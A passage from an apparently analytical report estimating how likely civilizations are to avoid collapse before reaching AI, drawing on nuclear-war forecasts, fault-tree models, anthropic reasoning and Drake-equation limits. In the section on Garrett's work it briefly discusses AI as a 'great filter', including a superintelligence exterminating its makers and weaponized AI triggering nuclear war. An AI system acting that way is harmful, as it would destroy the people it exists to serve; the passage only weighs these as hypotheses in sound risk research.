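On these assumptions, nearly four in five civilizations survive, although putting the 1% directly into the survival formula would suggest that few do.

The one-in-ten shares are only examples, and the evidence for the true shares is indirect. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites an estimate by The Economist that covid-19 caused about ten million excess deaths in 2021. World War II killed about 80 million people, yet engineers built the first electronic computers during it. So a death toll in the tens of millions need not stop technological progress. But a pandemic doesn't destroy power stations, and World War II left American industry undamaged, whereas a large nuclear war could destroy the main industrial regions of several continents in a day.

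Clancy suspects that even the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would not permanently change civilization's course. This is a judgement about terminal collapse, and it allows for a halt of some decades. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) are more worried. They write in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that a war using a large part of the American and Russian arsenals could cut food production for years and might bring down modern civilization worldwide.

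In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated and forecast global dangers. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median nuclear expert gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.55% chance of nuclear extinction, which implies that about one catastrophe in 15 would kill nearly everyone. The superforecasters' medians were 4% and 0.074%, which implies about one in 54. The share of nuclear catastrophes that end in terminal collapse should be higher than either figure, because survivors might also fail to rebuild.

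The two groups disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe, perhaps because they disagreed about nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

### False alarms

In 1979 a technician's mistake made the computers at NORAD, which watches for missile attacks on North America, mistake a war-games simulation for a real Soviet nuclear launch. The Strategic Air Command scrambled its bombers before it learned the alarm was false, according to Common Dreams' *Ticking Closer Nuclear Midnight* (2016). A year later a faulty computer chip caused another false warning, and the Pentagon woke the president's national security adviser.

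The yearly risk implied by such near misses depends on how many there have been and how likely each was to end in war. Five near misses since 1945, each with a 1% chance of war, would imply a risk of 0.06% a year. Twenty, each with a 10% chance, would imply 2.5%, which is 40 times as high. Either pair of numbers is hard to rule out. Governments may still be keeping some incidents secret, and there is no agreed line between a near miss and a routine fault. In 1979 several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone launched a missile, and nobody knows how likely those mistakes were. One team in the tournament concluded that any adjustment for near misses would be "very subjective".

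Barrett and colleagues tried to reduce the guesswork by splitting the path to war into steps with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. In the American system, a warning from one set of sensors leads staff to hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second set of sensors confirms the warning, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they still have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who must decide, before the incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated reply, whether to launch. That leaves half an hour at best, and almost no time if the missile comes from a submarine near the coast.

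The rate of war from each kind of false alarm is then a product:

alarms per year × chance that an alarm reaches the leaders × chance that they launch

The total is the sum of the products for every kind of alarm in both countries. For example, if the two countries together have 1.7 serious alarms a year, 3% of them reach the leaders, and the leaders launch in response to a fifth of those, the total is about 1% a year.

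The first number comes from public records, which show that the United States held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. It held two Threat Assessment Conferences in each of three of those years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia had alarms at similar rates and that neither country's rates had changed much since.

The other two numbers are harder to estimate because no false alarm has ever led to a launch. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every value between 0% and 100% as equally likely, then adjusted for the times when nothing went wrong. After n safe outcomes, this method gives an average chance of failure of 1 / (n + 2), which is 8% after ten safe outcomes and 3% after thirty. The estimate therefore stays high when there are few cases. Halving the number of false alarms would not halve the estimated risk,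 because fewer alarms provide less evidence that people handle them well.

They ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from the plausible range for each step.

| When leaders might believe a false alarm | Median yearly risk | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only during a US–Russian crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

Barrett and colleagues took one crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate, with each lasting 13 to 30 days. Crises would then take up about half a day a year on average, but they account for roughly half of the mean risk.

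At the median of 0.9%, a civilization would have a 48% chance of avoiding such a war for 81 years. If one war in three halted technology, 78% of civilizations would reach AI in that time. But across the 90% range, the chance of avoiding war runs from less than 1% to 98%, so the model rules out very little. Barrett and colleagues advise giving the ranges more weight than particular values. They think some of the probabilities are probably too high, but that the model may still understate the total because it omits many ways the systems could fail. It also leaves out deliberate attacks and every other nuclear power.

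In the same model, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have longer to check a warning. Another civilization might have made that choice early, or never made it, so Earth's rate could be far from the average.

### What nuclear experts expect

Surveys cover all the routes to nuclear war at once, but they rely on judgement. The largest is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread over about 20 years, those are yearly risks of 0.25% and 0.05%. A sample of the American public put the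 chance before 2045 at 10%.

The table sets these beside other surveys, most of which Williams and colleagues collected, in order of how bad the event would be.

| Event | Who and when | Forecast | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack anywhere | Security experts, 2005 | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat | Nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% by 2047 | 0.68% |
| Ten million deaths | Experts, 2024 | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
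| Ten million deaths | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| Death of 10% of humanity | Nuclear experts, 2022 | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| Death of 10% of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |
| Extinction | Nuclear experts, 2022 | 0.55% by 2100 | 0.007% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.074% by 2100 | 0.001% |

Only the top two rows exceed 0.28% a year, and a single bomb would be enough to count for either. Bombing one city would be horrific, but factories and laboratories elsewhere would keep working. A first use would threaten technology only if the war escalated. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) asked forecasters and experts about both the use of a weapon and the escalation after it.

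The superforecasters' answers also show how rough these figures are. Their estimated yearly chance of a war that kills ten million people is the same as that of a war that kills about 800 million. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because different people answered in different years and looked ahead to different dates, but a twofold difference in any of these rates means little.

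The surveys disagree more with Barrett and colleagues, whose median of 0.9% covers only one route to war between one pair of countries, yet is more than three times the experts' estimate for all routes and countries combined. The fault tree's wide range includes both survey medians, and its rule for events that have never happened raises its estimate, so the surveys are probably the better guide to the middle of the range. However, most survey participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, though South Asia supplied about as many experts as the United States, and none of the participants could check a forecast of this kind against experience.

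By the experts' estimates, nuclear war alone would not stop most civilizations. At their yearly risk of 0.25%, if every nuclear war that killed ten million people halted technology, 82% of civilizations would get through 81 years and 54% would get through 250. If only one in three of these wars did so, the shares would be 93% and 81%. Many of the wars would be regional, since the experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

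The experts also thought the risk could change. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. The median expert put the chance of fighting between Russia and NATO at 5%, but thought it would triple the risk. Six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would halve the risk, according to the median expert.

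### Catastrophes from every cause

The tournament also produced totals for all causes combined. Clancy used them to calculate the yearly chance that the world stays on its present course, and got about 99.85% from the superforecasters' answers and 99.3% from the experts'. If those yearly chances held for 250 years, the chance of staying on course throughout would be 69% and 17%, respectively.

They are not survival rates, though, because they also count the arrival of transformative AI as a loss. Clancy wanted to know how long past trends would remain a useful guide to the future, and transformative AI would end that just as a disaster would. The calculation therefore adds the chance of such AI by 2100, which forecasters had expressed as the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year. The superforecasters put it at 2.75% and the AI experts at 25%. More than half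 of the loss in the experts' case comes from reaching AI, which this report counts as success. Clancy also excluded engineered pandemics, to model them separately.

The tournament's forecasts of total risk are closer to the risk that matters for the argument. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. Clancy's method converts a chance P over 77 years into a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/77), which is 0.12% for the superforecasters and 0.29% for the experts.

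These totals include catastrophes that AI causes. Combining only the nuclear and biological forecasts roughly excludes those. The superforecasters gave 4% for nuclear catastrophe, 0.85% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. The experts gave 8%, 4% and 1.5%. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2100 is 5.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts.

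| What counts as a loss | Superforecasters, yearly | Survive 250 years | Experts, yearly | Survive 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy's measure, with AI arrival and without engineered pandemics | 0.15% | 69% | 0.7% | 17% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.12% | 74% | 0.29% | 48% |
| Nuclear or biological catastrophe | 0.08% | 82% | 0.18% | 64% |

With AI disasters left out, both groups' forecasts imply that most civilizations reach AI, even if every catastrophe halted technology. If only one in three did, the shares would rise to 94% and 86%. The bottom row is approximate because it combines medians from separate panels, some of them tiny (only 14 biosecurity experts took part). It also omits less familiar dangers and any collapse that kills fewer than a tenth of humanity, such as a slow decline as fuel runs out. If reaching AI requires machines that can sustain themselves, some AI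 disasters should be included in the total, which would put the experts' figure between 48% and 64%.

Past accuracy gives little reason to prefer the experts to the superforecasters, or the reverse. In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions with results by 2025, and that accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-run catastrophe than inaccurate ones. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. That rule does well on rare disasters until one happens, so its success is not evidence of how rare they are.

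The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic. In 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six, with one in ten from AI. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse with no recovery. Clancy subtracts the AI share and gets one in 15 for everything else, or about 0.07% a year. The superforecasters' rate for nuclear and biological catastrophes is about the same, but it is for the death of a tenth of humanity, which a civilization could recover from, while Ord counts only permanent losses. Leslie's 70% also implies 0.07% a year, though for extinction alone. Neither Ord's figure nor Leslie's includes temporary collapses. At Ord's rate, 84% of civilizations would avoid an existential catastrophe for 250 years. But if collapses of all kinds were more than about four times as common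 as existential catastrophes, most civilizations would fail to reach AI on the first attempt.

### The lifetimes of past states

Forecasts concern dangers that are at most a few generations old, but the historical record of societies that ended is much longer. The 336-year average lifetime of past civilizations, equivalent to a risk of 0.3% a year, is weakly supported because Kipping and colleagues took the lifetimes from a website, EnergySkeptic.com.

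A more careful study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023), applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study human deaths, to states that existed before the modern era. It covered 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose over roughly its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. In people, by contrast, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years.

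If the yearly risk starts low and then rises, more states can survive their early centuries even if the average lifetime stays the same. For example, a risk that climbs steadily from zero for 200 years and then stays level must reach about 0.41% a year to give a mean lifetime of 336 years. Under that risk, 54% of states last 250 years, compared with 48% under a constant risk with the same mean, and 93% last 81 years, compared with 79%.

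A more serious objection to using either record is that a state's technology usually survives the state. Scheffer and colleagues list conquest and coups among the immediate causes of a state's end, along with earthquakes and droughts. A conqueror usually wants the mines, workshops and engineers, and a coup may replace only the ruler. If a hundred states each had a 0.3% chance of ending in a given year, one would end about every three years, yet ironworking or printing might keep spreading without interruption.

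In comments published by the University of Exeter, Scheffer argues that the history of premodern states still matters because modern societies are not immune to what destabilized earlier ones, and perceived unfairness and scarcity could still drive violence. That is a reason to expect modern states to fail from time to time. But the yearly risk that civilization collapses depends on how often such a failure would set off something larger, such as a war between nuclear powers, and we can't estimate that from the lifetimes of premodern states.

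## What our survival and the silent sky can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of a nuclear war had been a constant h per year, the chance of 81 years without one would be e^(−81h). This chance is 5% when h is 3.7% a year, so the record rules out any higher constant rate at 95% confidence.

The rates that matter here are much lower. For a danger that began in 1945, the break-even risk is 0.86% a year. Surviving from then until now is 80% likely if the risk is 0.28% a year and 44% likely if it is 1%, so our survival favours the lower rate by only 1.8 to 1. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about 64%.

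Waiting longer would not help much, because excluding the break-even rate at 95% confidence takes 4.3 times as many safe years as there are in the interval, however long it is. On Earth that means about 350 years without nuclear war, and AI should arrive long before then. If only one nuclear war in three halted technological development, the upper bound on the rate of collapse from nuclear war would be 1.2% a year, still above the break-even rate.

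### An estimate from one unfinished lifetime

Kipping and colleagues use the same kind of evidence to estimate τ, the mean lifetime of technological civilizations. If the risk of collapse is constant, the chance that a civilization outlasts an age A is e^(−A/τ). That is the likelihood of what we observe, since we know humanity's age so far but not its final lifetime. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the weight each value of τ had before the evidence came in. They chose a prior of τ^(−1/2), meant to add as little information as possible, which gives

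τ^(−1/2) × e^(−A/τ)

This peaks at τ = 2A, twice the present age. Kipping and colleagues do not give A a value, because humanity has sent radio signals for about a century but a distant observer might have noticed its settlements much earlier. If A is 81 years, the peak is at a mean lifetime of 162 years, or a risk of 0.6% a year, and 61% of civilizations would last 81 years. A prior of 1/τ, a common choice when even a quantity's rough size is unknown, moves the peak to 81 years. The risk is then 1.2% a year and only 37% would last 81 years, so the choice of prior determines which side of break-even Earth falls on.

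The peak is also a poor summary, because survival, however long, cannot rule out very long lifetimes. Their total weight is infinite unless τ is given an upper limit. The table applies the method, with its original prior, to an age of 81 years.

| Highest mean lifetime allowed | Average estimate of the mean lifetime | Share of civilizations lasting 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 162 years | 103 years | 43% |
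| 810 years | 400 years | 75% |
| 8,100 years | 3,200 years | 92% |
| 81,000 years | 28,000 years | 98% |

When the ceiling is large, the average estimate is about a third of it, so the estimate depends mostly on the ceiling assumed. Kipping and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 9.4 times the present age, which would put humanity at the median age of all civilizations. They call this conservative because it practically rules out civilizations that last a million years.

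### Only survivors can ask

These calculations treat our survival as one of two outcomes we could have observed, but a civilization that died in year 40 would have nobody left to observe it. Any civilization that looks back from year 81 will find that it survived all 81 years.

The physicist Brandon Carter made the same point about the origin of life. He concluded that life on Earth is no evidence of the odds elsewhere, because observers must find themselves on a planet where life began, however likely or unlikely that was. Daniel Whitmire disputes this in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), arguing that we should weigh evidence we already have by how probable it was beforehand. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, illustrate this reply with a coin that has landed heads N times in a row. Although the tosses are over, we still judge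 whether the coin is fair using (1/2)^N, the probability before the first toss that a fair coin would land heads every time.

Suppose Whitmire is right and humanity counts as one ordinary success. On a loose definition of AI arrival, humanity may already have reached AI. Let f be the share of civilizations that reach AI, and assume at first that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the mean is 1/2. One success multiplies the weight of each value by f, which raises the mean to 2/3 and the chance that f is above 1/2 from 50% to 75%.

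*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows how easily such an inference can mislead. In its example, Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows from books that Wales and the United States exist, but not how many people live in either. If she learns that she was born in Wales, she should think it 75% likely that Wales has more people. The United States actually has far more, so Alice has reasoned soundly from a sample of one and still reached the wrong conclusion.

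Even the move to 2/3 depends on what the evidence is. If the evidence is that Earth in particular got through, its probability is f. If the evidence is only that some planet got through, its probability is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where N is the number of planets that could have done so. With a million planets, this second probability is almost 1 whether f is 1% or 90%. Brewer and colleagues reach the second formula for the abundance of life, and conclude that our existence rules out only hypotheses under which it is unlikely that any observers would exist.

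Baak and Snoek side with Whitmire but use the same formula to derive a lower limit of 0.051 on the expected number of communicating civilizations in the observable universe. That limit is evidence against theories that imply we should not exist, but it hardly constrains the share of civilizations that reach AI.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, went further and argued that survivors will systematically underestimate their danger. They imagine a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, that has a chance P of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a chance Q of surviving. People who look back afterwards find an eruption in their past with probability

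PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

because nobody is left to look back on the fatal ones. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to one in 11, so eruptions look 5.5 times rarer than they are. As Q approaches zero the error grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that past frequencies deserve no confidence at all when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

Their model keeps P and Q constant, and they apply it mainly to natural dangers that people estimate from Earth's own record. Evidence from elsewhere weakens the effect. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, which could not have killed us.

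Even if the argument were right, the shadow would be faint for nuclear war. It hides only outcomes that leave no observers, and people who survived the collapse of industrial society would still be observers. Nuclear experts' forecasts imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 15 would kill nearly everyone. With Q at 14/15 and P at 50%, we would underestimate the risk by a factor of 1.04 instead of 5.5. The shadow would, however, hide an engineered disease that left no survivors.

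Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no bias to correct. Survivors have evidence from both the number of eruptions they have lived through and the fact that they survived. Their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, since frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone by now. Ćirković and colleagues take survival for granted and draw conclusions only from the number of eruptions.

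To see how the two combine, suppose a species has survived 11 generations and one eruption, and that it has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The table compares a 1 in 11 chance of an eruption per generation (the observed frequency) with a 1 in 2 chance.

| Evidence | Value it favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| The species has survived 11 generations | 1 in 11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | 1 in 2 | 3.9 to 1 |
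| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

Looking only at the middle row makes the record seem far too reassuring. Thomas calls this mistake base-rate neglect, as when someone reads a medical test without asking how common the disease was. Taken together, the evidence supports the observed frequency, as it would for a coin.

A defender of the shadow could reply that survivors should not use the first row because they could not have observed anything else, just as a fisherman whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas answers that this depends on why the net has holes that size. If someone had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish.

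To test the point, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet is safe and who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She studies Earth's record and estimates the risk of eruptions in the ordinary way. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything she knows about that record. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill, even though a fatal eruption would have prevented him from making one.

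The argument assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, a premise Thomas acknowledges is disputed. Someone who did not yet know who they were could not follow this rule both before and after finding out, because learning one's identity favours worlds with fewer people. Thomas keeps the rule for people who know who they are and accepts whatever follows for those who do not. This seems the better choice, since otherwise an ordinary coin toss would need a different analysis whenever the result changed the future population.

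*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an online essay, reaches a similar result for the Cold War but starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers. The essay compares dangerous worlds, which have a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction, with safer ones, which have a 90% chance. Survival favours the safer worlds by 90 to 1, and the ratio is this large because the two chances are so far apart. Even if Thomas is right and our 81 years of survival count in full, they favour a risk of 0.28% a year over one of 1% by only 1.8 to 1.

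Evidence from other planets might avoid the dispute. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's late formation to argue that natural events sterilize a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that if the danger is constant, a planet's chance of surviving a given time does not depend on when it formed. Even if their bound holds, it excludes nuclear war and engineered disease, and nobody has a record of either from another planet.

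### A ceiling on lifetimes

Astronomers do have one observation about other civilizations, which is that they have not detected any. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, turn it into a limit on L with a short form of the Drake equation:

N = (habitable planets) × f_t × L / (years a planet can support life)

Here N is the number of civilizations that exist at one time, L is the average number of years a civilization lasts, and f_t is the share of habitable planets that ever produce technology. The estimate assumes a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for five billion years, and sets f_t to 1, its most optimistic value. N is then L divided by 5,000. If we are alone in the galaxy, N should be no more than about 1, so L should be no more than about 5,000 years.

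That ceiling is far too high to imply that most civilizations fail before AI. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5,000 years, 95% of civilizations survive 250 years. Rahvar and Rouhani consider it plausible that there are anywhere from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets, and the result changes across that range as follows.

| Habitable planets | Ceiling on mean lifetime | Survive 250 years at the ceiling |
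|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 years | 99.5% |
| 1 million | 5,000 years | 95% |
| 10 million | 500 years | 61% |

It would take about 14 million planets, all producing technology, to bring the last column below one half. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that they have found an upper bound, not an estimate of survival, and that real lifetimes could be much shorter. They also accept that civilizations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could coexist without noticing each other.

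The silence constrains only the product of f_t and L. If one habitable planet in a thousand produces technology, the ceiling on L rises to five million years. Baak and Snoek repeated a 2018 calculation by Sandberg and colleagues that gave every factor in the Drake equation a wide range. The galaxy had fewer than one expected civilization in 48% of cases, which fell to 32% after Baak and Snoek applied their lower limit. In those cases the galaxy could well be silent even if every civilization built AI.

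### If machines last, they should be visible

The 95% figure assumes that AI has no effect on how long a civilization lasts, but Dick and others expect machine civilizations to last for millions or billions of years. If each one is detectable for a million years, a mean lifetime of 5,000 years allows at most one civilization in 200 to reach AI. If each is detectable for a billion years, at most one in 200,000 can. This is the pessimists' best evidence from the silent sky, but it depends on technology being common. If f_t is one in a thousand, every civilization could produce machines that last a million years and the limit would still hold.

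Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter*, accepts that lasting machine civilizations should be visible, since machines would cope well with long journeys through space. Yet astronomers see no sign of civilizations that span many stars, and Garrett suggests that AI is the reason. He assumes that every technical civilization naturally develops AI and later superintelligence. Settling other planets could protect a species from a disaster on one of them, but he argues that this takes longer than building AI, so an AI disaster comes first. He puts L, the time a civilization spends communicating, at 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors, the number of communicating civilizations in the galaxy at a time, N, is about 0.01 × L, or one to two.

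Garrett's explanation for a lifetime that short requires most civilizations to build AI, but the same lifetime would also fit most of them collapsing first. If the risk of collapse were constant and the mean lifetime were 100 to 200 years, between 27% and 52% of civilizations would last 131 years, the time since Earth's first radio messages. If AI destroys them, nearly all of them could last that long before it does. Both cases give the same L and the same silence, so neither observation can show which is true.

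Of his two ways for a civilization to die, a nuclear war set off by weaponized AI explains the silence better, because it would leave no machines behind. A superintelligence that exterminated its makers would outlast them and could spread through the galaxy, so we would still need to explain why we don't see one. On the strict definition of arrival, however, a civilization destroyed by the nuclear war collapsed before it reached AI.

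Garrett (2025) has since proposed a "transcendence filter", which explains the silence without civilizations dying out. They instead outgrow any technology we could recognize. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, estimates that a machine civilization whose technology doubles every eight months or faster would be detectable for less than about 20 years. But a civilization that uses energy on the scale of a star must give off detectable waste heat, whatever its technology. The explanation therefore works better for machines that change how they communicate than for those that build around whole stars.

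Poor searching probably doesn't fully explain the silence. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, supposes that signals have reached Earth unnoticed since the first search 65 years ago. We would be likely to detect a signal from within a few hundred light-years today only if we had missed an implausibly large number of them, in some cases more than the number of habitable planets in that region. Detectable civilizations are therefore probably sparse nearby, which could be because few civilizations arise, because they die young or because they are quiet. Blanco and colleagues add that civilizations that keep collapsing and recovering would leave the galaxy silent most of the time.

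Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, draw a pessimistic conclusion from nobody having already occupied our part of the universe. They estimate q, the share of civilizations at our stage that go on to spread between galaxies. They use the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers in our position. A low q leaves more empty space for young civilizations like ours, so their method divides the prior weight of each value of q by q. If all values from 1% to 100% start out equally likely, this lowers the mean of q from about 50% to 21%. A civilization that gets past the remaining dangers and becomes able to expand should raise its estimate again. But their model counts a species that builds AI and stays at home as a failure, so a low q is compatible with most civilizations reaching AI.

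Finding a second civilization would help more than any of these inferences. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) makes the equivalent point about life: our existence guarantees life on our own planet, but not on any other planet in the galaxy. Detection would be biased toward long-lived civilizations, however. Kipping and colleagues assume that the chance of detecting a civilization is proportional to how long it lasts, and find that detected civilizations would last twice as long, on average, as civilizations in general. A long-lived machine civilization could therefore be the first one we find even if very few civilizations ever build AI.

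## Whether the risk rises with technology

Inferences from Earth's survival and the lack of detected alien signals mostly treat the yearly risk of collapse as constant. On Earth it has clearly changed. Nobody could have wrecked industry worldwide in 1760, but by the 1960s two governments could. A civilization may face its most dangerous years just before it reaches AI if new technology keeps adding to the danger, or early on if wealth and experience make it safer.

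### A risk that compounds

The simplest rising risk grows by a fixed percentage each year, like a debt. If it starts at h₀ and grows at a rate g, the hazard rate after t years is h₀ × e^(gt). Adding that up over an interval of T years gives the cumulative hazard:

H = h₀ × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

The chance of survival is still e^(−H). Suppose the risk starts at 0.01% a year and grows by 2% a year. Over 250 years, e^(gT) is e^5, or about 148, so H is 0.0001 × 147 / 0.02, or 0.74, and 48% of civilizations survive. The last column of the table uses a constant risk of 0.295% a year, which gives the same H over 250 years.

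| Interval | Yearly risk at the end, if growing | Survive, growing risk | Survive, constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.55% | 76% | 55% |
| 250 years | 1.5% | 48% | 48% |
| 300 years | 4.0% | 13% | 41% |

Lengthening the interval from 200 to 300 years lowers the chance of reaching artificial intelligence before collapse by 14 percentage points if the risk is constant and by 63 if it grows. The drop is larger when the risk grows because about half of the total risk over 250 years comes in the last 35.

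Survival also depends heavily on how fast the risk grows. With the same starting risk, 89% of civilizations survive 250 years if the risk grows by 1% a year, but 0.2% do if it grows by 3%. The starting risk matters less. Cutting it tenfold increases the time it takes for half of civilizations to collapse from 247 years to 362, whereas the same cut in a constant risk would make that time ten times as long.

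Sotos, whose basic model multiplies the number of people able to end civilization by each one's yearly chance of doing so, also tried a version in which that number grows. The formula is the one above, with the growth rate of the number, r, in place of g. It converts the median survival time under a constant number into a shorter one:

new median = ln(1 + r × old median) / r

If the annual risk of collapse grows by 1% a year instead of staying constant, the median lifetime of a civilization falls from 600 years to about 190. The share of civilizations that last 250 years falls from 75% to 27%.

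Over shorter periods, 1% annual growth in the number of capable people makes little difference. If AI follows dangerous biotechnology by fifty years, 94% of civilizations survive those years without the growth and 93% with it. But 1% is roughly how fast a population grows, and a skill can spread much faster. If the number grew by 10% a year from the same starting point, only 18% of civilizations would survive the fifty years. Sotos warns that exponential growth becomes nonsensical over long periods, since no planet has an unlimited supply of people to train.

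### Danger from time and danger from inventions

Whether a civilization should hurry depends on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in some condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, without a way to deflect asteroids, Earth is more likely to suffer an impact by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its total generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes.

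Nuclear weapons are mostly a state risk. Civilization survived their invention, but each further year with armed missiles adds some danger. Bostrom's "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, are closer to step risks, at least when the damage comes soon after the invention.

Suppose a civilization has to make five dangerous inventions on its way to AI, and each has a 10% chance of ruining it. The chance of getting past all five is 0.9^5, or 59%, whether they take fifty years or five hundred. A different order of discovery might improve those odds. If AI needs only three of the five and comes before the other two, 73% of civilizations reach it.

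A civilization that does everything twice as fast doubles g and halves T. If a state risk depends on the level of technology, the civilization goes through the same levels of danger but spends half as long at each, so H halves.

Faster progress could also make each invention more dangerous, because people have less time to test it before the next arrives. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the yearly risk as proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the pace halves the time needed to reach a given level of technology, so it multiplies the total risk in reaching it by 2^(ζ − 1). The total halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2.

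The table applies this to the 250-year example with a growing risk and to the five inventions. In the last column, each invention has a 19% chance of ruining a civilization that develops twice as fast as Earth and a 5% chance of ruining one that develops half as fast.

| Pace of progress | Interval | Risk from time spent (ζ = 0) | Five inventions (ζ = 1) | Five inventions, riskier when rushed (ζ = 2) |
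|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Earth's | 500 years | 23% | 59% | 77% |
| Earth's | 250 years | 48% | 59% | 59% |
| Twice Earth's | 125 years | 69% | 59% | 35% |

If the danger comes from inventions alone, the safest choice is to stop inventing, though that also rules out AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version of the paper that if some danger already exists, the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and may easily be high.

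If risk depends on the level of technology, a civilization's chance of reaching AI depends on why it takes a long time, as well as how long it takes. If two civilizations both need 300 years, one that is slower at everything has a 41% chance of reaching AI. One that advances at Earth's pace but finds AI harder to build has a 13% chance, because its other technology keeps getting more dangerous in the meantime.

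According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the years before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. Those state risks could still exceed the break-even risk of 0.28% a year, so the comparison doesn't settle whether most civilizations reach AI. The same discussion includes Kenzi Amodei's objection that the great filter is a reason to doubt Bostrom's judgement.

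### A model in which risk rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner wanted to know whether faster growth endangers civilization in the long run. Their model gives an economic reason for risk to rise for a time and then decline. A society's level of technology, A, sets the most it could consume. It consumes a share x of that and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky methods of production or by paying for services such as pandemic detection:

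consumption = A × x

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the risk if policy stays the same, while halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. A society that did both would consume as much as before at half the risk.

A planner chooses x to balance present consumption against the chance of having a future. While the society is poor, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the risk rises with technology, by 2% a year in the example. As the society gets richer, each extra unit of consumption is worth less and the future is worth more, so the planner eventually starts giving up consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution as countries develop.

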